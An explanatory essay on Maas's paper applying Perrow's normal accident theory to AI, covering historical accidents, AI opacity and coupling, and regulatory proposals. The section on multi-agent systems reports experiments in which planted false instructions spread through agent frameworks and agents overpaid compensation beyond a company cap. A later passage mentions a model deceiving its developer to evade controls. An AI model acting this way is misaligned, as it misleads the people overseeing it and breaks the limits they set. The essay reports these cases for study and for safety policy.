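# Matthijs Maas on "normal AI accidents" and what they mean for regulation

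## Perrow's theory of accidents and the paper that applied it to AI

*Regulating for 'Normal AI Accidents'* (2018) is an AI policy paper by Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar then at the University of Copenhagen's law faculty. It appears on pages 223–228 of the proceedings of the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society, held in New Orleans on 2 and 3 February 2018. Maas argues that many AI systems are so opaque, and so closely tied to other fast systems, that some serious accidents are inevitable. He says regulators should plan for these accidents, because preventing them all through design would mean giving up many of the technology's benefits.

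The term "normal accident" comes from the American sociologist Charles Perrow, whose book *Normal Accidents* appeared in 1984. Maas's reasons for extending the term to AI concern opacity, speed, mixed incentives and competition, and all of them depend on Perrow's theory. The theory began with Perrow's study of a single accident for the presidential commission that investigated it.

### Three Mile Island

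At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the main pumps at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania stopped feeding water to the steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor core. This caused the turbine and then the reactor to shut down automatically, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*, Perrow (1981) writes that the trigger was probably a faulty check valve that let water in where it did not belong. Staff had noticed the fault before and had failed to fix it.

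Pressure in the reactor's cooling circuit rose, and a relief valve opened. It should have closed once the pressure fell, but it stuck open, and coolant escaped through it for more than two hours. A light in the control room indicated that the valve was closed. Engineers had added the light after an earlier failure of the valve, but it showed only that the system had sent the signal to close. The operators could not rely on readings from the valve's drain pipe either, because the valve had been leaking for weeks.

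The core was now losing water, and no instrument measured how much it held. According to the regulator's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the operators judged the core's water level from the level in the pressurizer, the vessel that regulates pressure in the circuit. That level was high, so they thought the core was covered and worried that the pressurizer would fill completely and damage the plant. Following their training, they throttled back the emergency pumps that were injecting water at high pressure, which deprived the core of the water it needed.

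So many alarms were sounding that the operators had to turn some off, and at one point the computer's printout ran an hour and a half late. About two hours into the accident, someone who had just arrived saw what was wrong. More than half the core melted. In *Accidents, Normal*, a 2001 encyclopedia article, Perrow writes that all of it might have melted if the newcomer had not been there.

Perrow counts four failures. Three had happened before, the fourth was in a newly installed safety device, and the staff could easily have handled any one of them alone. A normal accident, or system accident, is one in which several failures interact in a way nobody foresaw. Perrow calls such accidents "normal" because they are inevitable given the kind of system, however often they happen. "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once," Perrow (1999) writes in the second edition of *Normal Accidents*.

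An earlier incident raises the question of whether the Three Mile Island accident was inevitable. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a plant near Toledo, Ohio, and the operators cut back the injection of cooling water, as operators later did at Three Mile Island. The Davis-Besse reactor was running at about nine per cent of capacity, and its operators found the valve in time. An engineer from Babcock & Wilcox, which built the Three Mile Island reactor, investigated and wrote a memo urging that every plant with the same equipment be warned. The memo was still circulating within the company when the Three Mile Island accident happened.

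That looks like a preventable failure of communication, and the presidential commission read it that way. Perrow replies that the memo stalled partly because some of the company's experts feared that its advice would itself overfill the pressurizer. He adds that operators have to decide about the injection before they can know what kind of leak they have. When the company did send out new instructions, they proved dangerous at another plant within months, and the company changed them back to something close to the old ones. These events show that one memo would not have settled the matter. But an indicator of the valve's actual position would have broken the chain of failures and stopped this particular accident. Perrow's argument is more plausible as the claim that, in this type of plant, another chain of failures will form sooner or later even if this one is removed.

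### Complexity and coupling

Perrow holds that two properties together make a system liable to such accidents. The first, interactive complexity, means that the system's parts can affect each other in unplanned ways that operators cannot see or understand at the time. This has little to do with how sophisticated the system is. Building F-16 fighter planes is difficult, but Perrow calls it "linear" because the steps follow an expected sequence and a fault at one station stays visible there.

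One example in Perrow's book is the tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis*, which grazed a sunken wreck in the Mississippi. The gash happened to be where an oil tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, thinned in the heat, and leaked past a shaft into the engine room, where it evaporated and exploded. The crew turned hoses on the fire, and the water spread the oil. The cargo and the engines interacted because they were close together, although no designer had connected them.

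Other sources of complexity are feedback loops, instruments that give only indirect information (the valve light) and parts that serve more than one purpose. Such shared parts can lead to a common-mode failure, in which one component fails and disables several functions at once. For instance, a chemical plant may use waste heat from one stage to warm another, so a fault in that link can upset both. Maas uses the term differently, to emphasize that operators cannot tell where the error began.

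Tight coupling means that a system has no slack, whereas a loosely coupled system leaves people time to improvise. In a tightly coupled system, processes cannot wait, steps must come in a fixed order, only one method reaches the goal, and any buffer or substitute has to be built into the design. The steam generators at Three Mile Island could boil dry in two or three minutes, compared with fifteen or thirty in some rival designs.

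Perrow sets the two properties against each other in a grid:

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Rail transport, dams, power grids | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions |
| Loose coupling | Most manufacturing, trade schools, the post office | Universities, mining, research firms |

Only the top right cell is prone to normal accidents. A dam can fail terribly, and its tight coupling means that nobody can contain the failure, but engineers can understand what broke. A university has many unexpected interactions but survives them because someone can stand in for an absent teacher and a dean can delay or reverse a bad decision. The cells differ in degree, since most interactions in every system are linear. A system's position can also change, as when separation rules and narrow routes made air traffic control safer by loosening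 its coupling.

Engineers usually deal with unreliable parts by adding backups and alarms. Perrow thinks this often makes matters worse, because each new device is one more part that can fail or interact with the rest. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. If a complex, tightly coupled system could kill hundreds of people in one accident, Perrow thinks society should instead abandon it, scale it back sharply, or redesign it to be simpler and more loosely coupled.

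### Can good organisation solve the problem?

Perrow doubts that well-run organisations could manage the risk, because tight coupling and complexity call for different people to be in charge. Tight coupling calls for central command, since events move fast, the correct sequence is fixed, and only people at the top can see the whole system. Complexity calls for local discretion, since only the operators on the spot can make sense of a strange combination of small faults, and they must be free to depart from the manual. A railway can run on central command and a university on local judgement, but a nuclear plant needs both at once. Perrow writes of the effort to reconcile them that "we could not find a way to have both". In the encyclopedia article he is slightly more cautious, calling the combination "difficult, and perhaps impossible".

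A rival school of researchers, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied organisations that run hazardous technology with very few accidents, such as American aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They called these high reliability organisations, and credited their safety record to constant training, learning from near misses (events that could have become accidents but did not), backups, and agreement at every level that safety matters. They also thought such organisations had found a way round Perrow's dilemma, because people follow the hierarchy in routine work, but in an emergency authority passes to whoever knows most about the problem, whatever their rank. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) has since applied this school's ideas to AI.

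These cases refute Perrow only if they belong in the dangerous cell of his grid, and Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, argue that they don't. Air traffic control is safe because its designers divided the sky into separate sectors and keep aircraft well apart. A carrier can delay or divert its planes in peacetime, which is when the researchers observed it. La Porte and his co-author Paula Consolini themselves wrote that people in these organisations know almost everything technical about what they are doing, which interactive complexity rules out by definition. This argument seems right, and it makes high reliability theory much less relevant to systems that nobody fully understands.

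The same three engineers think Perrow is too pessimistic. They complain that he considers only redundancy as a safety measure, when engineers can also remove hazards, simplify designs and loosen the coupling. Their approach, called system safety, treats an accident as a failure to control the whole system. The complaint is unfair to Perrow, who also recommends loosening the coupling. He points out, for example, that there is no engineering need to put pools of spent fuel on top of nuclear plants. The real disagreement is over trade-offs. Dulac and colleagues believe that simpler designs can usually achieve the same basic goals with some loss of efficiency and function, while Perrow expects owners and governments to refuse that loss.

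In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested which of the two schools better explained accidents and near misses in the American nuclear forces, an organisation with strong reasons to be careful. By Perrow's account, normal accident theory did. Training had often been ineffective. Units had failed to learn from accidents, or had drawn lessons that made things worse, because group interests and pressure to perform took priority over safety. Sagan thus gave Perrow's pessimism an organisational basis that the 1984 book had only sketched.

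The record of the nuclear forces is still awkward evidence, because it consists largely of disasters that did not happen. Perrow's book describes a false alarm in 1980. The warning system routinely sent its command posts a test message in the same format as a real attack warning, with a zero in place of the number of missiles. A 46-cent chip failed and changed the zero to a 2. Bomber crews started their engines, but within minutes staff established that the alarm was false, because neither satellites nor radar showed a launch. The incident can be read as the start of a normal accident, since a trivial fault acted through a link that the operators could not observe, but a high reliability theorist would point to the independent sensors and the people who checked them. Sagan's comparison shows that the nuclear forces did not behave as high reliability theory says safe organisations do, though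 it cannot show that a catastrophe was inevitable.

### Disasters the theory leaves out

Perrow writes in the encyclopedia article that designers, managers and workers made large mistakes at Bhopal, at Chernobyl, and in the Challenger and Exxon Valdez disasters. All four were clearly avoidable, he says, and none was truly a system accident. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) likewise describes the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents* as treating Bhopal, Challenger and Chernobyl as serious failures of management. Readers still often take every famous technological disaster as support for Perrow's theory. MIT Technology Review's review of *Normal Accidents* (2000), for example, declared that the same four disasters had borne out his warnings perfectly.

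In the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*, Perrow writes that engineers opposed the launch of Challenger, which broke up in January 1986, and that managers told them to stop thinking like engineers. The sociologist Diane Vaughan had explained the decision by the "normalisation of deviance", the gradual acceptance of departures from safe procedure. Perrow objects that this explains the decision by culture rather than power. Neither explanation requires that failures combined in a way nobody could have understood.

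Perrow calls these preventable accidents "component failure accidents" and says they vastly outnumber system accidents, even in dangerous systems. A shuttle flight belongs in the top right cell of his grid, but that doesn't mean every shuttle accident was a normal accident.

Perrow himself also misjudged how widely the theory applies. The 1999 edition carried a postscript on the year 2000 computer problem, which he considered the "quintessential" normal accident of the time, according to Princeton University Press, its publisher. When the date came, many systems failed, but the failures stayed isolated. Programmers had made many repairs in advance, but Perrow also concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than he and others had thought. He then suggested that the theory suits single systems, such as a plant or an aircraft, better than the loose connections between them.

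Maas does not discuss these limits. He lists Apollo 13, Challenger and Columbia among the catastrophes that scholars have used normal accident theory to understand, and cites page 23 of Perrow's 1984 book. Challenger was lost in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, so the book can support only the Apollo 13 example. Others may well have applied the theory to the shuttles, but Perrow rejects it for Challenger. The mistake does not directly damage the argument about AI, which rests on features of AI systems. But it blurs the distinction between inevitable accidents and those that managers could have prevented, which regulators need. If managers overrode a warning, the remedy is to stop managers from doing that, and calling the accident inevitable would excuse them.

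## Why Maas expects AI systems to have normal accidents

Opacity and speed are the most important of Maas's four reasons, because he uses them to argue that AI systems have Perrow's two properties, complexity and tight coupling.

### Complexity and opacity

Maas calls a system complex when it has many interlocking parts or contains "black boxes" whose workings operators can only infer from the results. He thinks AI systems fit this definition, partly because all software contains bugs and partly because nobody can formally prove how a trained neural network will behave. The network's output may vary by chance, and no simulation can include every situation it will meet in use.

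To show how common bugs are, he cites an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code. At that rate, a program of 100,000 lines would contain between 1,500 and 5,000 errors. Perrow is concerned with faults that combine, and *n* errors can form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, or about 1.1 million pairs at the low end and 12.5 million at the high end. Most of these pairs will be harmless because the two errors never affect the same operation, but no team could test them all. Accidents can also involve more than two faults, as at Three Mile Island, where there were four failures.

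The estimate depends heavily on how carefully people test the software. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a think-tank report that Maas relies on throughout, gives the same average but adds that rigorous testing has cut the rate to between 0.1 and 0.5 errors per 1,000 lines in some cases. The same program would then have 10 to 50 errors and at most 1,225 pairs, which a team might be able to check. But the problem returns in much larger programs. The F-35 fighter runs on more than 20 million lines of code, so even rigorous testing would leave 2,000 to 10,000 errors.

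A bigger problem is that the figure applies to code that people write. A neural network's behaviour comes mostly from numbers set during training, so there are no lines of code in which to count mistakes. The program that runs a network can be free of bugs while the network still goes badly wrong. Scharre describes image classifiers that identified animals, with more than 99.6 per cent confidence, in images that looked to people like static or wavy lines. Bug counts support the claim that large software systems contain hidden faults, but they don't show how often a trained model will fail.

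It is easier to show that testing is difficult. When eight F-22 fighter jets first deployed to the Pacific, their onboard computers all shut down as the jets crossed the international date line. The date line was well known, but testers had not discovered how crossing it would affect the software. If an AI system meets a wider range of situations, there are more such interactions for testers to miss.

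Opacity also makes failures hard to trace. If an AI system produces a disastrous output, the cause may be a faulty sensor, biased training data, an input that an attacker designed to mislead the system, or a virus. Operators who cannot identify the cause may repair the wrong part.

Safe organisations learn from near misses, but Maas argues that for some AI applications nobody knows what a near miss would look like. This is perhaps the most original point in the paper. At Davis-Besse, an engineer could investigate the stuck valve, but a model that reaches the right answer for a bad reason looks from outside like one that works. A long record without accidents may therefore give little warning of the eventual failure or its size.

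### Coupling at machine speed

Many AI systems make decisions and carry them out faster than a person can react, and other systems act on the results immediately. Maas gives high-frequency trading, cyberspace and the battlefield as examples, and thinks the coupling there may be tighter than in a nuclear reactor. He concludes that a person "on the loop", who only watches and can intervene, will sometimes be too late.

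The stock market provides the best illustration. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones Industrial Average lost nearly 10 per cent of its value in minutes, in what became known as the Flash Crash. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, whose findings Scharre summarises, the crash began when an automated program made a very large sale. The sale would normally have taken several hours, but the program sold without regard to price or time and finished within 20 minutes. High-frequency trading programs at other firms reacted to the selling, and prices collapsed.

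Others dispute this explanation. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a London trader with using algorithms to manipulate the market, and an official at another regulator said his conduct had helped create the conditions for the crash. Independent researchers found several causes. In all of these accounts, automated trading at least made the crash worse, and programs that rival firms had built separately affected each other before anyone could understand what was happening. That is close to what Perrow described. However, the program that made the large sale was not opaque, since its flaw can be explained in one sentence.

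Maas follows Perrow in thinking that safeguards can cause accidents. Developers may add performance monitors, automatic fail-safes, or tripwires that react to suspicious behaviour. Any of these can fail without anyone noticing, which makes it harder to find where a problem began. Safeguards also encourage automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system without checking it, as American Patriot missile crews did in 2003 when they shot down friendly aircraft. People who feel protected may also take greater risks.

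Stock market circuit breakers, which halt trading when a price falls too fast, complicate this claim. Regulators introduced more of them after the Flash Crash. Scharre reports that small flash crashes continued, and that more than 1,000 breakers tripped on one day in August 2015. The breakers did not prevent sudden falls, but they put slack back into the system by giving people time to think. The objection to safeguards is therefore much weaker for devices that simply stop the process than for those that add new connections.

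### Aims besides safety

A hazardous system becomes safer if people report its faults and learn from them. Maas expects AI developers and operators to do this badly. A developer with a release deadline has a reason not to mention an oddity that seems insignificant. A company may keep a security incident secret because the details could reveal how its system works. Operators also give up some safety for performance. Some AI systems are designed to act quickly and in surprising ways, such as those that probe computer networks for weaknesses by trying unintuitive attacks.

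These incentives are plausible, although the studies he cites on trading safety for performance are about nuclear weapons, not AI companies. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) has since argued that AI developers are now in the condition Vaughan described at NASA.

If so, there is more reason to expect accidents, though not necessarily normal accidents. When a team hides a known fault, any resulting accident is closer to what Perrow calls a component failure accident. The incentives matter to his theory less directly, by leaving in place more small faults that might later combine.

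### Competition and the "flash war"

Maas allows two exceptions to his argument. The first is decisions that take effect slowly. A biased algorithm that advises on criminal sentences does harm, but courts and prisons act on its advice at human speed, so someone has time in principle to notice errors or test the results statistically. The second is sectors such as healthcare and transport, where everyone involved wants safe operation and even rivals have a reason to share what they learn.

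Maas thinks competition removes both the slow human step and the shared interest in safety, most completely in war and in cyberspace. A force that waits for a person to check each decision may lose to a faster opponent, so the human check disappears. The shared interest in safety disappears because the opponent wants the system to fail and will try to hack it or feed it false data. Competing systems must also act on incomplete and unreliable information.

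At the extreme, automated forces on two sides could react to each other and escalate a conflict before any commander had decided to. Maas calls this a "flash war", a term he takes from a 2016 talk by Scharre. The term deliberately recalls the Flash Crash. Regulators can halt trading in a market, but Scharre points out that nobody can call "time out" in a war.

Such a war would not give people the few minutes that a Soviet officer had in 1983 to question a warning of nuclear attack. The warning system reported that five American missiles were on their way. The officer, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he reported a malfunction. He was right, since the satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as launches.

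No flash war has happened, and Maas presents it only as a possibility. There is more evidence of the pressure that could lead to one. He warns that a technology race could lead even well-meaning governments to deploy systems they have hardly tested. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) denies that there is an AI arms race, but accepts that believing in one could make competitors test their systems less thoroughly. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the American advocacy group ARI, reports that the US Secretary of War has called for AI adoption at "wartime speed".

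The exceptions look fragile even in peacetime. Maas writes that human institutions slow down sentencing algorithms only "for now". An agency that also automated the next step would lose that protection. Makers of medical software and self-driving cars want to avoid accidents, but they also want to reach the market before their rivals.

### Does AI meet Perrow's conditions?

Maas writes that emerging AI systems "meet all of the relevant criteria" for normal accidents, but he does not measure the complexity or coupling of any AI system or place one on Perrow's grid. In his conclusion, he says only that it "appears plausible" that many AI applications are more prone to such accidents than nuclear power or aviation.

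Maas's argument is weakest where it links opacity to interactive complexity. In a passage that Scharre quotes, Perrow says the essence of a normal accident is "the interaction of multiple failures that are not in a direct operational sequence". A neural network that mistakes static for an animal is a single part failing for reasons nobody understands. If a person checks each of its outputs before anything else happens, the system around it may be quite linear. The Flash Crash, by contrast, came from the interaction of programs, at least one of which followed a simple rule. Opacity makes an accident harder to diagnose while it is happening, which Perrow also cared about, but it doesn't by itself create unplanned connections between parts. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), applying Perrow to a particular AI deployment "requires an account of the relevant interactions".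 Maas gives at least an outline of such an account for markets and battlefields, but not for AI in general.

An "inevitable" accident may also be very rare. If an accident has probability *p* on any given day, the chance of at least one in *n* days is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which approaches certainty for any *p* above zero. With a daily risk of one in a thousand, the chance passes one half in under two years. With a risk of one in a million, that takes about 1,900 years. Both accidents are "inevitable", but a regulator would treat them very differently. Scharre is more careful on this point, saying that normal accidents may be unlikely in any short period and that nobody can predict their rate accurately. Using many copies of a system makes an accident likely sooner, and because identical copies share the same flaws, they may all fail together.

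Inevitability also doesn't determine how bad an accident will be. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies the system safety approach to AI. Engineers identify the dangerous states a system could enter, then redesign it to rule them out or add controls that bring it back to normal. They can do this without predicting every chain of faults, just as a circuit breaker halts trading after a price fall, whatever caused it. But someone still has to recognise the dangerous state, and opacity and missing near misses would do the most harm at this step.

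### Errors that spread between AI agents

When Maas wrote, he could point to few AI systems made of many interacting AI parts. Companies now link several agents, which are language models given tools and roles, so that each works on another's output. These chains have the kind of interactions his argument depends on, and researchers have begun to test how errors move through them.

Some of this work offers arguments but no new measurements. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, warn that agents that are safe individually may not be safe together. They expect errors to cascade, agents built on similar models to fail on the same inputs, and agents to agree with each other's mistakes instead of checking them. Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Agent Safety*, add that a model supervising others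 may share their faults, which would extend Maas's worry about safeguards. They say experiments to validate their framework are still to come. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, reason from hypothetical scenarios, including one in which AI agents that trade electricity follow each other and make the market volatile.

The experimental results are more mixed. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested six popular frameworks for linking agents. They planted one false statement, an outdated notice about a change of data source, in the instructions of the agent that began each task. In five of the frameworks, every agent eventually repeated the statement or relied on it, even where some agents were assigned to review the work.

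Repetition helps explain the spread. In the researchers' model, each agent that has accepted the error gives its neighbours another chance to accept it. If a single message had a 50 per cent chance of convincing an agent, messages from three others would convince it with probability 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5 per cent. The spread also depended heavily on where the error started. In two frameworks where a supervising agent coordinates the workers, an error planted in the supervisor reached every agent, while an error planted in one worker reached about 10 per cent of agents in one framework and 16 per cent in the other.

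In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how inserted errors affect the final answers of groups of AI agents. They built the groups on three Qwen models and gave them questions that require facts from several documents. Accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on average when all the agents that shared an input received the same wrong information, but by only about 2 to 4 points when a single agent received it. The groups absorbed most isolated errors, so the greater danger in these tests was a common-mode failure, in which one bad input misleads many agents at once.

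These two experiments mainly concern coupling. The errors travelled along channels that designers had built for passing messages, which Perrow would call a linear sequence, however fast it runs. Yu and colleagues could predict from measurements of individual agents which arrangements would react most strongly to an error, with a rank correlation of 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect ordering. They predicted the size of the effect less well, and they had chosen the errors themselves. Still, engineers who can rank a system's weak points in advance are better placed than the operators at Three Mile Island were.

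A study of simulated office work shows unplanned interaction more clearly. In *EAIR*, Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026) had five customer service agents handle successive complaints from the same customer. Each agent could pay compensation up to its own limit, and the company capped the total. Together, the agents broke the cap in 47 of 60 runs, although individual payments could stay within the agents' own limits. Under more pressure to perform, agents paid out more and checked the payment history less often, much as Maas expects of people with aims besides safety.

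Many errors did not reach the end of the process. In another simulation, later steps caught 60 of 96 information handover errors before they reached the customer. In a third, agents often sent a contract to the wrong reviewer, but the failure lasted until approval in only 6 of 240 runs.

Ma and colleagues also tried to design out the failures. They used AI agents to diagnose what had gone wrong and change the workflow, then ran the repaired versions 100 times. The original failures occurred in only 3 runs, and the compensation cap held in all 20 of its runs. But audits of those runs produced 30 findings beyond the failures the researchers had set out to study, including new risks close to the old ones. The repairs support the engineers' view that hazards can be designed out, at least when someone has already found them, while the new findings fit Perrow's expectation that removing one chain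 of failures would leave others.

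## What the paper asks of regulators

Maas first warns regulators not to rely only on a human in the loop, a person who must approve each of a system's actions. His proposals for what regulators should do take up barely a paragraph, and he calls them "largely speculative" because nobody has a clear answer for preventing normal accidents. But he thinks AI has one advantage over a nuclear plant, in that people can configure it in many ways. For example, a hospital could let the same model advise a doctor or act on its own, and switch between the two without rebuilding anything.

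### The human in the loop

Maas writes that without broader measures, a human check at best provides someone to blame after an accident and at worst adds another source of error. His first point draws on an early version of *Moral Crumple Zones*, by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

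Newspapers blamed the Three Mile Island accident mainly on human error. The presidential commission wrote that it would have been a minor incident "except for human failures". Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes. She objects that the people who designed the control room and ran the plant attracted less attention, although they had determined what the operators could know and do.

The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 followed a similar pattern. Ice blocked the aircraft's Pitot tubes, which measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots did not understand what was happening, and all 228 people on board died. American headlines focused on the pilots, although Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the tubes on other aircraft. Elish adds that automation had left the pilots with less practice at flying by hand, and that people are bad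 at taking over suddenly in an emergency.

In a less clear example, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and Uber's system had disabled the car's original automatic braking, which would probably have prevented the collision. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that he might seek charges against the safety driver. The driver may have been watching a television programme at the time and so may have deserved some of the blame, but could still have received too much of it.

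Operators do not always take the blame. When the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, and by then investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Her article is about public blame rather than legal liability, so it doesn't show that courts will punish operators unfairly.

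The European Union's AI Act makes the legal question pressing. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them and stay alert to automation bias. Under the Act's 2024 text, this requirement would apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it by up to 16 months. According to an article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, such a duty could trap operators. If nobody can meaningfully control a system, whoever operates it breaches the duty just by running it, and victims can then sue that person or their employer for negligence.

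The Act avoids the simplest form of the mistake Maas warns against, because it also requires developers to manage risks and test for accuracy. But telling overseers about automation bias will not give them more time to act. Maas's exception for slow decisions suggests a better rule, under which human approval counts as a safeguard only if the person has enough time and information to refuse.

Diplomats have debated "human control" over the use of force since the mid-2010s, often adding the word "meaningful", according to a policy brief from the Dutch think tank HCSS (2025). Maas (2019) argues in *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?* that many military uses of AI will remain prone to normal accidents, which makes assurances of meaningful human control "largely inadequate". He does not reject arms control, and also argues there that shared norms can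 slow the spread of military AI and that communities of experts can help bring about agreements.

The history of partly automated weapons supports him. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian passenger jet. By the Stanley Center's account, the ship's Aegis system had identified the jet as a fighter, and the crew trusted the system too much to challenge it, partly because its interface was so complex. Having a person make the decision did not prevent the error. Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) traces such accidents to the way contractors develop military software, and favours getting user feedback before the final stage of testing. Human control may still be worth demanding for accountability, but it is much less convincing as a guarantee against accidents.

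### Slack, speed and opacity

A normal accident needs both complexity and tight coupling, so reducing either one should in principle be enough to prevent such accidents. Maas therefore asks regulators and developers to make AI systems less tightly coupled or less opaque wherever they can.

Reducing the coupling means putting delays, buffers or stopping points between an AI system's decision and its effects. Suppose a company's AI agent makes one payment a second and staff need ten minutes to notice a fault. The agent will have made 600 wrong payments by then, or ten if the company limits it to one payment a minute. But the limit also makes the agent 60 times slower, and the company may have bought it for its speed. Perrow would expect the company to refuse the limit, at least until an accident costs more than the delay.

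Governments have even more reason to refuse in war. The European think tank cep's *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI* argues that constraints based on meaningful human control make strategic sense only if countries can verify that their rivals accept them too. Otherwise, the side that holds back puts itself at a disadvantage without making war any safer. The same objection applies to slower weapons.

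This suggests starting where rivals have the strongest common interest in avoiding an accident. In *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (2023), Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke argue that AI in or around nuclear weapons has a much greater potential for global catastrophe in the near term than autonomous weapons do. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* cites a November 2024 agreement between presidents Biden and Xi on keeping nuclear weapons under human control. If Maas is right about human control, however, such an agreement needs to protect people's time to decide as well as their authority to do so.

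Reducing opacity may mean choosing a simpler, possibly less capable model, or investing in research on how models reach their outputs. Maas recommends funding this "explainable AI" research and AI safety research in general. This is his least controversial proposal because it costs mainly money and takes no system out of use. It also does the least on its own, since even a program with a simple rule helped set off the Flash Crash. A regulator who has to choose should usually loosen the coupling first, because that limits damage even when nobody understands the fault.

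Maas also suggests limiting a system's autonomy or speed when people use it outside its intended environment. A company would still keep most of the benefits in ordinary use. But it is hard to know where that environment ends, as the F-22's trouble at the International Date Line showed.

Flight 447 shows a second difficulty. The autopilot did give up control when its airspeed readings failed, so the pilots had to take over at the worst moment. A limit on autonomy is safe only if the system can slow down or stop without creating an emergency. A trading program can do this, but an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air. Elish reports that Google changed the focus of its self-driving car programme after deciding that it could not reasonably solve this "handoff problem".

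### Varied designs

Maas proposes that regulators encourage variety in the AI designs and networks that people use, so that a single flaw does not disable many systems. If five firms rely on the same model, and it has a 1 per cent chance of failing on a given day, there is a 1 per cent chance that all five are affected at once. If they use five models that fail independently at the same rate, the chance that all five fail on the same day is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion.

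Variety does not reduce the total number of failures, though. The chance that at least one of the five models fails on a given day rises from 1 per cent to 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9 per cent. The firms replace a rare shared disaster with more frequent small failures, which is an improvement if those failures stay small.

Perrow gives a reason to doubt that they will. The five firms form ten pairs, and if they all use one model, engineers can learn something about every pair by testing how that model interacts with a copy of itself. If each firm uses a different model, engineers have ten different pairings to test. Variety protects against a shared flaw but does little to prevent harmful interactions. Maas presents it as a way to insulate systems from flash crashes, but the programs in the 2010 Flash Crash already came from different firms.

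Models from different companies may not fail independently, since developers often train them on similar data. They can also fail together if they all receive the same false information, which caused most of the damage in the experiments by Yu and colleagues. Using a variety of models is also expensive, because each design needs its own testing and maintenance, and someone has to pay for a second-best model when one is clearly better. Variety makes the most sense for systems that work separately, such as the software of different hospitals, and the least sense for systems that constantly react to each other.

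### Incident reports

Maas wants the law to align organisations' aims with safety, particularly by getting them to exchange best practices and share incident reports. Companies would lose some secrecy and perhaps some reputation, but operators could learn from each other's failures, as other nuclear plants might have done if the memo written after Davis-Besse had reached them.

Researchers at Stanford University have since argued for adverse event reporting for AI, which drug regulators have long used to learn about harm after a product goes on sale. The EU's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents since August 2025. California's frontier model law, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days.

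These laws deal mainly with harm that has already happened. The EU defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, so a close call does not count. California's definition is mostly similar, but it also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, even if nobody is hurt, as long as the deception materially increases the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. This legally defines one kind of near miss, which partly answers Maas's worry that nobody would know what an AI near miss looks like.

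However, it covers only one kind, and developers have to notice the deception first. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) lists other problems, including unclear definitions of "AI incident", late detection and the difficulty of giving companies a reason to disclose. Better definitions would not help when a model reaches the right answer for a bad reason, since there would be no event to report.

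Some near misses are easy to record. When a circuit breaker halts trading or a reviewer rejects an AI agent's decision, the safeguard leaves evidence that something went wrong. Regulators could ask for these records without first working out what every hidden failure looks like. Operators would still have to study the records, and a company that expects to be punished for each report has a reason to make its safeguards less sensitive.

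Reporting is harder still between rival armed forces. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the existing Incidents at Sea Agreement, as a forum for sharing information about military systems that use machine learning. This could help commanders recognise that an incident was an accident before they respond to it. The forum is less likely to reveal the cause, because an enemy could use that information to defeat the system.

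### Precaution, liability and insurance

Maas appeals to the precautionary principle as a legal basis for many of these measures. The principle holds that lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious harm. He considers it especially relevant to normal accidents in AI because they are likely but uncertain. It fits the problem well, since regulators can't learn exactly how a normal accident will happen until after it has happened.

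The precautionary principle is less useful for choosing between measures. Varied designs and additional monitors can cause new failures, so a regulator could invoke precaution for or against them. The principle more clearly supports measures that remove connections or add time. The Future Society reports disagreement over whether incident management should be precautionary or should only respond to harm.

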